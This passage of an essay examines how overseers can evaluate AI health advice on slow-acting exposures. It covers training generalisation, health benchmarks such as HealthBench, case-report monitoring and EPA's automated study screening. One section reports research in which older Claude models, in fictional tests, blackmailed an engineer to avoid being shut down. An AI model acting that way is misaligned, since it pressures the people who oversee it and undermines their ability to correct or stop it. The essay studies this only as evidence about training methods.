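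The objection about paternalism is harder to dismiss. A chatbot that pushes people towards what is good for them has to assume some view of what that is. Choice and transparency reduce the problem, but the paper admits that defaults and labels can still steer people. On chronic exposures, though, much of the advice concerns facts. Whether a solvent raises the risk of Parkinson's disease does not depend on anyone's values, even if the decision to keep using it does. Accuracy about the risk should not be optional, especially since a man who hopes to keep his cleaning system is unlikely to pick the coach.

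The remaining objection is that long-term outcomes are too noisy and too private to measure. Anderson and colleagues agree that measuring them is difficult and propose voluntary follow-ups days or weeks later that collect as little data as possible. That works well for advice about a quarrel with a friend, but not for advice about a chronic exposure, where the harm can take decades to appear.

### Whether good habits carry over

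A developer can quickly check some of an advisor's answers, such as the dose of a painkiller or the contents of a published study. If training on these questions made the advisor honest and careful in general, the advisor might also give honest and careful advice about a preservative, even though nobody can check that advice.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that something like this can happen. Older Claude models sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the tests, but its rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used examples in which the assistant also explained its values, the rate fell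 to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much text.

The researchers then trained the model on a new set of conversations, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. The assistant was never in trouble and had no tools to misuse. On the blackmail tests, this training worked as well as the largest set of close copies, with one twenty-eighth of the text. It also did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour, where training on the close copies had brought little improvement. The quality of the reasoning seems to have been crucial. When the researchers skipped the final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate of bad behaviour was 19%.

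A developer who trains an advisor on thousands of correct verdicts about known chemicals may be repeating the first of these experiments. The advisor could become accurate about those chemicals but improve little on others. Training it on examples that explain why a study of 10,000 people cannot rule out a small harm seems more promising, because that explanation applies to any substance.

The shopping study also found some transfer. Liang and colleagues trained a model only on shopping and then gave it general tests of truthfulness. Its average accuracy on questions that tend to elicit made-up answers was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 after standard training. Its tendency to change answers to suit the user is more relevant to slanted advice, and disappointingly, that barely fell, from 68.5% to 66.7%.

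Other results are less favourable still. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes trying to shape a model's behaviour by adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems partway through training. The effects appeared in tests that resembled the documents but tended to vanish after later reasoning training, and they did not extend to more realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues had found that similar documents helped and that the benefit survived further training. The two teams used different models and documents, so both may be right. Lindsey, writing at the same company seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, is more pessimistic, saying that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

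What a model learns from an example may depend on the documents it was trained on beforehand. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then on identical examples, and the models could end up with different values. Suppose a developer rewards an advisor for warning people about asbestos, lead and tobacco. The advisor might learn to describe evidence accurately or to warn people about everything, since the examples fit both lessons equally well. Documents that explain the purpose might make the first lesson more likely, and the developer should also include plenty of harmless substances in the examples.

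Automated research may soon make the checkable part of this work much easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers and worked on tests the agents had not optimised for. But the team chose these faults because public benchmarks can measure them, and contrasts them with tasks where flawed human judgment would let an automated researcher's errors pass. Benchmarks can measure slanted advice, but not a shared error about a chemical.

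None of these experiments tested advice about chronic exposures, but an overseer could run one that did. The developer would train one copy of a model on quickly checkable health questions with full explanations, and another on the same questions with only verdicts. The overseer would then backtest both copies on questions about slow harms that researchers settled only after the model's training data ends, scoring separately how fairly each copy described the earlier evidence and whether it was right.

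Good habits could improve the first score without improving the second. An advisor with good habits would not have known in 2009 that vitamin E raises the risk of prostate cancer. But it could have told a man who asked that a large trial had found somewhat more cancers with the vitamin than without, and that the difference might or might not be due to chance.

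## Tests of AI health advice graded by experts

People can judge whether an advisor has such habits by reading its answers. AI companies usually ask physicians to set the standard. The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It measures how closely an answer matches what physicians think a good answer should contain, so its value for questions about chronic exposures depends on what physicians know about those exposures.

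### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations between a chatbot and a member of the public or a health professional. According to *Medmarks* (2026), language models wrote most of them from situations that physicians had listed, and 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the scoring criteria. *ClinConsensus* (2026) counts 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, as *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains, and a language model marks whether the answer meets it. An answer's score is its points divided by the most it could earn, and the overall score is the average across all conversations. For example, an answer that earns 12 of 20 possible points but makes a mistake worth −5 scores 7/20, or 35%.

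One subset, HealthBench Hard, has 1,000 especially difficult conversations. Another, HealthBench Consensus, has 3,671 conversations and uses only 34 criteria that several physicians approved, on matters such as when to send someone to hospital. A newer test, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the newer test's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations, and that answers written by physicians scored 43.7 out of 100.

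OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, because a long answer has more chances to meet criteria. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

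OpenAI thinks the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling", where the remaining differences between leading models mean little. An older result supports this. *MeditronFO* (2026) cites a score of 57.6 for gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model that OpenAI released in August 2025, while GPT-6 Astra scored 56.9 before the length adjustment. The older model may have written longer answers, but a year of progress very likely improved the quality of health advice.

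Some of the noise comes from disagreement among the physicians. To check the model graders, OpenAI had two to five physicians judge whether answers met the consensus criteria, which produced 29,511 judgments. *MeditronFO* reports that the physicians' agreement with one another had a macro F1 of 0.672, where perfect agreement scores 1 and guessing about 0.5. A language model that graded the same answers scored 0.698. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* had reported a similar result for OpenAI's own grader.

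A model that predicts physicians' verdicts as well as another physician does can reasonably replace a physician as a grader, but it will probably share physicians' errors.

### How many questions concern chronic exposures

HealthBench's seven themes include emergencies, uncertainty and asking the user for missing details, but none is about exposures. Published descriptions of the test do not include the number of exposure questions. If healthy eating, supplements or food safety came up as often as in the Copilot study, about one conversation in 25, they would account for roughly 200 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Only some of those would concern harm that takes decades to appear.

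If an advisor's score on all 200 exposure questions fell by 25 points, its overall score would fall by only one point, which is less than the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. An overseer should therefore ask for a separate score on these questions. The conversations are public, so anyone could pick out the relevant ones and calculate it.

Broader rankings have the same gap. None of the six tests in Artificial Analysis' *Healthcare & Medical Index* is specifically about exposures. They cover skills such as medical knowledge, reasoning over long records and avoiding made-up answers. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the index with a score of 58. One example task comes close to the subject of exposures, since the model must judge whether a dermatology team should adopt a procedure with limited long-term evidence and identify which questions the team still needs to resolve.

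### Answer keys and consensus

Some tests of medical AI have an answer key that does not depend on the graders' opinions. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI tested its diagnostic system on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system and a group of physicians could ask questions and order tests before naming the disease. The system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, even though they had reference materials.

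Each of those cases had a known final diagnosis, often confirmed by a biopsy or a laboratory test, so the system could disagree with every physician in the study and still get full marks. An advisor that disagreed with every physician about a preservative would lose marks under a consensus rubric even if it was right. Consensus tests are therefore poor at showing that an advisor is better than the experts, though they can show that it matches them.

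### Tests on toxic chemicals, indoor air and lead

Three recent tests come closer to chronic exposures, and each has an answer key of some kind.

*ToxReason* (Park, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can predict which organs a chemical damages and explain how. Toxicologists describe such damage as an adverse outcome pathway, a chain of events that starts when a chemical acts on a molecule in the body and ends in disease. For example, a drug may activate a hormone receptor in the liver that slows the burning of fat, so fat builds up and the liver becomes diseased. The test covers 193 chemicals and damage to the liver, heart or kidneys. Models receive the chemical's structure and laboratory results for similar chemicals. Another language model compares their explanations with the published pathway and scores them out of 10.

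The models with the most accurate predictions did not give the best explanations. GPT-5.1 gave the best explanations of the 11 models tested without extra training, with an overall score of 5.5, but its predictions were the worst of the five commercial models. A version of DeepSeek-R1 predicted best, but its explanations scored slightly below those of a model with about one-seventeenth as many parameters. The test covered only 193 chemicals, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Still, an overseer who grades only an advisor's reasoning should not assume its conclusions are equally good.

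Park and colleagues also trained a small model with rewards for both prediction and reasoning. It outscored all the larger models on prediction and on overall explanation quality. This is encouraging for process-based oversight, though the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement in prediction came from rewarding the reasoning.

The test is less informative about everyday exposures. Its questions give no dose or length of exposure. Every chemical it covers is linked to at least one kind of organ damage, so it cannot measure how often a model would raise a false alarm about a harmless one. The researchers checked the grading model against an algorithm that compares the steps of an explanation with those of the pathway, and their results largely matched. But both used the same published pathway, so neither could have detected a mistake in it.

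Niu and Yan (2026), in *AOP-Smart*, tested three models with 20 questions about the contents of the pathway database. The models got 15% to 35% right from memory and 95% to 100% when the researchers supplied the relevant entries. The improvement is less dramatic than it looks because many of the questions were about catalogue numbers, which few toxicologists would know from memory. The result is a good reason to let an advisor look things up, but it does not show that the database is correct.

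Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five older models readings from indoor sensors, along with a safety limit for each. In 20 of the 60 scenarios, several readings were high but none exceeded its limit. US workplace rules have a formula for mixtures of substances with similar effects. It divides each concentration by its limit and adds up the results, and a total above 1 is a cause for concern. One scenario had these readings:

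| Substance | Reading | Limit | Reading ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide (parts per million) | 56 | 70 | 0.80 |
| Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | 1,640 | 2,000 | 0.82 |
| Fine particles (micrograms per cubic metre) | 44 | 55 | 0.80 |
| Organic vapours (parts per billion) | 810 | 1,000 | 0.81 |

The total is 3.23. In scenarios like this one, the models usually noted that each reading was within its limit and concluded that the air was safe. DeepSeek was a partial exception, recommending 59% of the expected actions, such as opening a window. When a single reading was over its limit, all five models almost always noticed.

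The models' mistake matters for chronic exposures because most people take in many substances at once, each below its limit. But the answer key is open to criticism too. The formula is meant for substances with similar effects, and carbon monoxide and fine particles harm the body in different ways. Iqbal also attributes the limit of 55 for fine particles to the World Health Organization's 2021 guidelines, which recommend no more than 15 on average over a day and 5 over a year. By that standard, the particles alone made the air in this scenario unhealthy, which would have been a more accurate answer than the one in the key.

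The marking was also too strict, as Iqbal acknowledges. When a reading was over its limit, Gemini recommended 77% of the right actions but scored only 2% on whether action was needed. Models often lost marks for giving the verdict and the reason in separate sentences.

Afane, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Can LLMs Help Allocate Public Health Resources?*, asked chatbots to distribute 1,000 lead tests for children among the neighbourhoods of Chicago, New York and Washington, D.C. The chatbots could search the web, in some cases for more than 20 minutes. The researchers then checked whether each chatbot's top three choices in a city matched the three neighbourhoods they themselves considered most at risk.

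The best of the five set-ups, ChatGPT 5 in its "deep research" mode, found six of the nine areas, and the average was 46%. Two set-ups missed the Washington postcode where the share of tested children with high lead levels was almost twice that of any other. Afane and colleagues found that the chatbots often used outdated figures and were influenced by articles that described a neighbourhood as deprived but gave no lead data.

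The researchers built this answer key themselves. Their formula combines the share of tests that find high lead levels, the share of children not yet tested and the share of residents with public health insurance. The weights are partly a matter of judgment, and a chatbot got no credit for choosing the fourth-ranked area. A city could check the formula within months by sending some tests to the areas the formula ranks highest and some to the areas a chatbot recommends, then counting how many children with high lead levels each set finds. Few exposure questions can be checked this quickly, because the check requires a measurement, like lead in the blood, that researchers have already linked firmly to the harm.

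### Advice that experts later withdrew

Medical consensus is often wrong about everyday medical practices. In *A Decade of Reversal* (2013), Vinay Prasad and colleagues reviewed ten years of articles in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and found 363 that tested an established practice. In 146 of these (40%), the practice was no better than a simpler or older alternative, or was worse. Another 138 (38%) supported the practice, and the rest were inconclusive. Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) searched more than 3,000 randomised trials in three leading journals and found 396 reversals. That is about 13% of the trials, but this figure is not comparable to the 40%, because most of the trials tested new treatments.

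The 40% figure can't be applied to medicine as a whole, because researchers are more likely to test a practice that somebody already doubts, and journals may prefer surprising results. But each of the 146 practices was in use until a study contradicted it, and a panel of physicians would probably have approved many of them the year before that study. Mistaken advice on chronic exposures is likely to go uncorrected for longer, because researchers can seldom run a trial to test it.

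For example, from the 1960s many doctors recommended margarine instead of butter, because butter is rich in saturated fat, which raises cholesterol. Manufacturers hardened the vegetable oil in most margarines by adding hydrogen, a process that also creates trans fats. In the 1980s, American health campaigners pressed fast-food chains to stop frying in beef fat, and many switched to partially hydrogenated oil.

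In 1990 the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan fed 59 volunteers three diets for three weeks each. Trans fat raised "bad" LDL cholesterol almost as much as saturated fat, and unlike saturated fat it also lowered "good" HDL cholesterol. Three years later, Walter Willett and colleagues reported on 85,095 American nurses they had followed for eight years. The fifth of the women who ate the most trans fat had 50% more coronary heart disease than the fifth who ate the least (95% confidence interval 12% to 100%). Alone, this result deserved some suspicion, because the nurses belonged to one of the cohorts in which hormones had seemed to protect the heart. It was much more convincing alongside the feeding experiment, which had controlled what people ate. In 2015 the FDA ruled that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe.

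If OpenAI had built HealthBench in 1985, a physician writing criteria for a question about butter would reasonably have given points for recommending margarine. An advisor that questioned the health effects of hydrogenated oil would have lost those points, although a few scientists had been raising the issue since the 1950s. Other physicians, and a model trained to grade like them, would probably have given similar scores, and training on those scores would have made the advisor recommend margarine more consistently.

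Today's models also repeat some advice that experts have already withdrawn. In *Facts Fade Fast* (2025), Juraj Vladika and colleagues collected 512 questions on which the conclusions of systematic reviews had changed, and found that all eight language models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. An up-to-date panel can catch these errors because the corrections have been published. It would now mark down an advisor for recommending trans fats, but it cannot mark one down for recommending a food whose harm nobody has discovered yet.

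### What experts can grade without knowing the answer

A scientist in 1985 who did not know that trans fats were harmful could still have graded an answer about margarine. A good answer would have included three statements that the scientist could check in a library: margarine improved total cholesterol compared with butter, no large trial had compared their effects on heart attacks, and the effects of eating trans fats for decades were unknown. OpenAI already lists "explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence" among its aims for health answers. For answers about chronic exposures, criteria like this should account for most of the points.

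Suppose a user asks whether the preservative from the earlier example is safe to eat every day. The only study of people followed 10,000 who ate it and 10,000 who did not for 20 years, and 4% of each group developed the cancer. By the usual sample-size formula, such a study has an 80% chance of detecting an increase of about 8 cases per 1,000 people. The true increase is 2 per 1,000, but neither the advisor nor the graders know that. A rubric might look like this:

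| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Reports that the study found no difference in cancer | 4 |
| Says that the study could easily have missed an increase of a few cases per 1,000 people | 8 |
| Says that the study cannot rule out cancers that appear after more than 20 years | 5 |
| Cites only sources that exist and that support what it says | 6 |
| Suggests an easy way to eat less of the preservative, for users who prefer to be careful | 3 |
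| Calls the preservative proven safe or proven harmful | −8 |

An answer that correctly cites the study and concludes that the preservative is proven safe earns 4 + 6 − 8 = 2 points out of 26, or 8%. An answer that meets every good criterion except the suggestion about eating less earns 23 points, or 88%. Neither score depends on whether the preservative is harmful.

The rubric shares a weakness with HealthBench. An answer could meet every positive criterion, still call the preservative proven safe, and score 18/26, or 69%. Many users would remember only the reassurance. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test with 2,500 cases, addresses a similar problem by requiring answers to meet enough criteria together, so that strength in one area cannot fully make up for weakness in another. An overseer could go further and give zero to any answer that claims proof where none exists.

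Experts can also check whether an advisor's confidence changes by the right amount. Suppose the advisor initially considers no harm and 8 extra cancers per 1,000 people equally likely. After reading a study that found no difference, it should put the probability of that harm at about 2%. If the possible harm is instead 1 extra cancer per 1,000, the probability should fall only from 50% to about 48%, because a study of this size can barely distinguish so small a harm from none. An advisor that drops to 2% in both cases is overconfident, and a statistician can show this without knowing the preservative's true effect.

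Many physicians have little practice in calculating what a study could have missed, so a panel grading answers about exposures should include epidemiologists, toxicologists and statisticians. Their agreement would also need testing, because nobody has measured it for a rubric like this one. It might well be higher than on HealthBench, since looking up a citation takes less judgment than deciding whether an answer is suitably cautious.

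The length adjustment could also discourage honest answers. The original HealthBench subtracts 2.99 points per 500 characters, so an answer loses about 1.8 points if it includes a 300-character explanation of what a study could have missed. The advisor scores better by leaving the explanation out unless a criterion rewards it.

An advisor might also learn to add the same warning about small studies to every answer. The warning would earn points on the preservative question but would be misleading about smoking, where the evidence is overwhelming. The overseer should therefore include questions with well-established answers and deduct points for unjustified doubt. Even then, an advisor could describe the evidence perfectly but be poor at judging which untested substances are dangerous. The overseer can detect this only by asking questions with known outcomes, for instance in a backtest.

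## Case reports and the monitoring of AI systems in use

Experts can grade an advisor's answers before anyone acts on them. Once people are using the advisor, an overseer can also look for users who have come to harm. Doctors have found several dangerous drugs this way. One doctor sees a strange illness, asks what the patient has taken and publishes a case report, and other doctors recognise the pattern.

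### When eight patients are enough

Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany as a sedative in 1957, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. Some of them had babies whose hands or feet grew almost directly from the trunk, a defect so rare that most doctors had never seen it. In November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz told the manufacturer that he suspected the drug, and the company withdrew it in West Germany within two weeks. By then it had injured roughly 10,000 children worldwide.

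Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a closer comparison with chronic exposures because its harm took much longer to appear. From the 1940s doctors prescribed this synthetic oestrogen to prevent miscarriage. In the late 1960s a Boston hospital treated several young women for a vaginal cancer that almost never occurs at that age. In 1971 Arthur Herbst, Howard Ulfelder and David Poskanzer compared eight such patients with 32 women born in the same hospitals at about the same time. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant with them, and none of the other 32 mothers had. If DES were unrelated to the cancer, the chance that all seven mothers who took it would be mothers of patients would be about one in 2.3 million.

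Later studies put the daughters' risk of this cancer at about one in 1,000, half the excess risk from the preservative in the earlier example. Eight patients were still enough to reveal it, because there would have been almost no cases without DES. A hospital that looked after 5,000 people who eat the preservative would see about 210 cancers instead of 200, an increase smaller than the typical chance variation of about 14.

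DES also raised the mothers' own risk of breast cancer by roughly 30%. Breast cancer is common, so no doctor could have spotted the increase among individual patients. Researchers found it only in the 1980s, by comparing thousands of women who had taken the drug with thousands who had not.

Drug regulators now search automatically for patterns in the reports that doctors and patients send them. In 2001 Stephen Evans and colleagues described a simple method, the proportional reporting ratio:

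PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports that link the drug to a particular illness and b is the number that link it to anything else, while c and d are the same counts for all other drugs. They treated a ratio of at least 2 as a possible warning if there were three or more cases and a statistical test indicated that the result was unlikely to be due to chance. An AI company could apply the same formula to users' complaints, with topics of advice in place of drugs. This might well reveal an advisor that recommends a fast-acting poison. But for the preservative, the ratio would be about 1.05 even if users reported every illness they had, and they would have no reason to report a cancer to a chatbot company.

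### A man who replaced salt with bromide

In August 2025, doctors published a case in which a chatbot may have contributed to a poisoning. A 60-year-old man had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and wanted to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT and then spent three months using sodium bromide obtained online instead of salt, according to 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*.

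*His psychosis was a mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes a man who arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him and soon began to hallucinate. Doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. They diagnosed bromism, a syndrome caused by long overexposure to bromide. It was common a century ago but is now rare. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range.

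Even with such an extreme level, the diagnosis was not obvious. Psychiatric Times (2025) notes that his unusual laboratory results did not point to bromism until the doctors learned about the exposure. This is partly because automated blood tests often register bromide as chloride, so the patient appears to have too much chloride (*Bromisoval-induced bromism with status epilepticus mimicking Wernicke’s encephalopathy*).

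In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the doctors Audrey Eichenberger, Stephen Thielke and Adam Van Buskirk did not have the patient's conversation log, so what ChatGPT told him is unknown. From the dates, they thought he had used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. When they asked GPT-3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide. It noted that context mattered, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. This test makes it plausible that he received a dangerous answer but does not prove it, because chatbots vary their answers and his earlier messages could have changed the reply. Bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products, so he may also have applied a correct statement about cleaning to his food.

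OpenAI referred a reporter to its terms, under which users should not rely on its output as a sole source, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism' syndrome*. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* reports that a spokesperson also said the company was training its products to prompt users to seek professional advice. Such a prompt could have helped here, since a doctor would probably have told the man not to eat bromide. It would help less with the preservative, because the doctor's advice would be based on the same incomplete studies as the chatbot's.

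Doctors traced the man's illness to bromide even though his exposure was chronic, with three months of daily use. Bromide builds up in the body, and it made him ill while he was still taking it. His symptoms were alarming enough to put him in hospital, a blood test could detect the bromide, and he could remember what he had eaten and why. If the salt substitute had instead caused bladder cancer 25 years later, the bromide would have left his blood long before the diagnosis, and his doctor would probably have asked about smoking rather than about what he put on his food in 2025.

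An overseer who relies on case reports will mostly see fast and striking harms. News coverage adds to this imbalance because a man with hallucinations is more newsworthy than a slightly higher cancer rate. A lack of reports about long-term harm is therefore very weak evidence that an advisor's long-term advice is safe.

### How many people act on a chatbot's advice

In a 2025 trial reported in *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI*, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned 2,302 people in the United Kingdom to spend 20 minutes talking with GPT-4o about either a personal problem or a lighter topic, such as a hobby. The problems concerned health, careers or relationships. About 75% of the people who received advice later reported following it. Two to three weeks after the conversation, their well-being was no better than that of those who had discussed lighter topics.

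*Tailored to you* (2026), a later study of personalised chatbots, cites the trial as evidence that people act on AI advice. It is good evidence of that, but the 75% does not measure how many people changed their behaviour because of the chatbot. Participants reported their own actions, and some would have done the same things anyway. For example, someone a chatbot reassures about a preservative may already have been eating it for years.

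The trial also used a language model to check the conversations, and it rarely flagged advice as breaking safety guidelines. This is reassuring about obvious dangers, such as telling someone to stop taking a necessary medicine, but not about shared errors.

Studies of this kind often last three weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,364 people either discussed personal topics with one of three chatbots over three weeks or used no chatbot. That was long enough to detect a change in whom they wanted to ask for advice, but it is only about 0.3% of the time a cancer might take to appear if the delay is 20 years. Three weeks would have been too short even for the bromide case, in which the man reached hospital after three months.

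Researchers could make such trials more useful for chronic exposures, without waiting for disease to appear, by asking participants after one year and again after five whether they still eat the food or take the supplement. They could check some of the answers against purchase records or blood tests. Overseers need to know how many people still follow the advice years later, because a slow poison does little harm to people who take it for only two weeks.

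### How a regulator decides which studies to read

A regulator's mistake can affect people who have never used a chatbot. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses machine learning to help choose which studies its staff read when they assess a chemical. The software does not decide whether the chemical is safe, but it can affect the decision by leading staff to skip a relevant study.

EPA's *Draft Systematic Review Protocol Supporting TSCA Risk Evaluations for Chemical Substances* (2021) describes how staff find studies of a chemical. They search scientific databases for the chemical's names, remove duplicates, and filter the results with a program called SWIFT-Review. To find studies of health hazards, the program searches each reference's title, abstract and keywords for a fixed list of terms. Staff do not screen references in which it finds none of these terms.

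For studies of how people come into contact with the chemical, the program instead learns from about 480 relevant and 474 irrelevant references that EPA gave it. It scores each new reference by how closely its title and abstract resemble the relevant set, and only references above the 60th percentile go forward. For studies of workplace exposure and industrial releases, the cut-off is the 80th percentile, which excludes about four in five. EPA tried the median in a pilot but found it let through too many irrelevant papers.

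Two people then independently read each remaining title and abstract. For large collections, they use a second program, SWIFT-Active Screener, which learns from their decisions as they work and moves the references most likely to be relevant to the front of the queue. It also estimates how many relevant references are left. The staff stop when they have screened 95% of the references that the program predicts are relevant. Finally, people read the full text of the papers that pass.

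This saves a lot of work. In an example from *Evidence Mapping for Engineering & Exposure*, by Lopez, Hou and colleagues, staff had to screen only 371 of 1,403 references by hand. Nobody read even the abstracts of the other 1,032 at this stage.

If the program estimates that there are 100 relevant references, staff can stop after finding 95, since the last five may not matter much. But that total is only an estimate, and if there are really 120, staff have found only 79% of them. The missing references are also unlikely to be random. A paper on an unexpected kind of harm may use different words from the papers staff have already accepted, so the program would rank it low. No one rejected the paper, so there is no written reason for its absence, and readers of the finished assessment may never learn that it exists.

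Human screeners miss studies too, especially after hundreds of abstracts, so ranking may still produce a better review for the same money. EPA also checks the reference lists of older assessments and the studies mentioned in public comments. These checks are good at recovering well-known papers, but less good at finding an obscure one that nobody has cited yet.

A random check would help with obscure papers. If staff read 300 of the 1,032 leftover abstracts, chosen at random, and found none relevant, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the leftovers, or roughly ten papers, were relevant. (With no hits in n random checks, the upper limit is about 3/n.) One of those papers could still be the study that mattered most.

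### Which steps were automatic for one solvent

The industrial solvent 1,1,2-trichloroethane shows how EPA applied the procedure to a real chemical. EPA's *Draft Systematic Review Protocol for 1,1,2-Trichloroethane* (2026) gives the method for each step:

| Step | Method |
|---|---|
| Filtering studies of health hazards | Fixed search terms |
| Filtering studies of exposure | Machine learning from examples |
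| Ordering titles and abstracts for screening | Machine learning from staff decisions |
| Reading full papers on hazards | Staff |
| Rating the quality of studies | Staff judgment, after critics objected to numerical scores |

The searches found 6,955 references in 2019 and another 1,276 in 2025. Of the new references, 369 passed the hazard filter, and staff selected five to read in full. None of the five met the final criteria.

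EPA tested the search terms by having people screen references that the filter had left out. They found that fewer than 5% were false negatives, meaning relevant studies that the filter had missed. EPA gives only the percentage, which could still represent many studies. If it refers to the references left out, and there were 4,000 of those, 4% would be 160 relevant studies. The test covered only the search terms, not the later decision to stop at 95%.

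Rules written by people keep some studies out of full review by default. For the 2025 search, EPA looked for human studies of skin damage, or of effects elsewhere in the body after people breathed the solvent. Staff were to label other relevant human studies "supplemental", so a new study linking the solvent in drinking water to cancer would not, by default, have received a full review. EPA stresses that it still considers supplemental studies and can return to them if needed.

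EPA labels case reports with fewer than 20 people as supplemental. This makes sense for common diseases but is riskier for rare and distinctive ones. In 1970, Herbst described seven patients with vaginal cancer, before the comparison that implicated DES. Under this rule, that report would have been supplemental. An overseer could make an exception for clusters of a very rare disease.

### Human verification and the withheld assessments

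EPA has been planning AI tools that would do more than rank papers. *EPA leans on AI to spur faster chemical reviews* (Borst, 2025) describes a proposed "AI Chemist Assistant" that would search for information on a chemical and others with similar structures. EPA thought it might save hundreds of staff hours per review. A second tool, EcoVault, would summarise scientific studies and answer staff questions about them. EPA's internal list of AI projects grew from 17 in late 2024 to 103 by August 2025.

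The agency's policy at the time prohibited staff from relying on AI-generated answers without thorough verification. A spokeswoman said AI would make chemical reviews "more efficient and robust". The American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers, also supported human review and enough openness for outsiders to reproduce results.

Verification works well for claims that staff can compare with a source, but less well for omissions. If EcoVault reports that a rat study found no tumours, a toxicologist can open the study and check. If the AI Chemist Assistant finds eight similar chemicals and misses a ninth that causes cancer, the toxicologist could verify all eight and still reach the wrong conclusion. To catch the error, someone has to repeat at least part of the search without the tool, which takes some of the time the tool was meant to save. Borst (2026) reports in *Watchdog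 warns of safety shortcut in EPA chemical reviews* that EPA is also trying to speed up its long-delayed chemical reviews, so staff may find it hard to spare that time.

Outsiders have so far been unable to read EPA's own assessments of its most important AI tools. In March 2026 the advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) requested records on EPA's use of AI, including screening tools for seven chemicals (PEER, 2026). According to PEER's *Groups Appeal EPA’s Refusal to Release Impact Assessments* (2026), the only relevant records EPA found were its 2025 list of AI projects and a set of final impact assessments for "high-impact" tools. EPA reported no records in 13 other categories.

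According to PEER, EPA claims that the impact assessments fall under the deliberative process privilege, which lets an agency withhold internal discussions that come before a decision so that staff can give frank advice. PEER and its partner, the Free Information Group, announced in September 2026 that they were appealing. They argue that the public has a right to know how these tools affect health, safety and rights.

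The privilege has a reasonable purpose, but it is harder to justify for a finished assessment of a tool already in use. Federal rules require an agency to complete an impact assessment before it deploys a high-impact tool. A tool is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as health. EPA could argue that a program for ranking studies doesn't qualify, because people read the studies and make the decision. A critic could reply that the program determines which studies those people read. Without the assessments, outsiders cannot tell which view EPA has taken.

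Under US law, this privilege expires when a record is 25 years old. If EPA still has the assessments, a researcher could therefore obtain them in the early 2050s, when a slow-developing cancer caused by one of today's decisions might be appearing.

### Records that would have to last for decades

The doctors in the bromide case could not get a log of the patient's conversation with the chatbot, though it was probably less than a year old. For *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) did have excerpts from their patient's exchanges, so they could describe how the chatbot had appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice.

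Suppose researchers discover in 2056 that the preservative causes cancer. To find out what part AI advice played, they would need to know what each version of each popular chatbot had told people about it, during what period, and how many people had asked. A company could record most of this without keeping everyone's private conversations. It could ask each new version a fixed list of 2,000 questions about exposures, 20 times each because answers vary, and save the answers. At 3,000 characters per answer, they would take up about 120 megabytes per version, less than many phone apps.

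The fixed list would miss questions that nobody thought to include, so the company should also keep the model itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Investigators could ask the old model new questions if they still had software to run it. They would also need the hidden instructions the company gave the model and copies of any web pages it retrieved, since both can change an answer. They would need the rubrics and rater instructions from training to learn why it gave bad advice.

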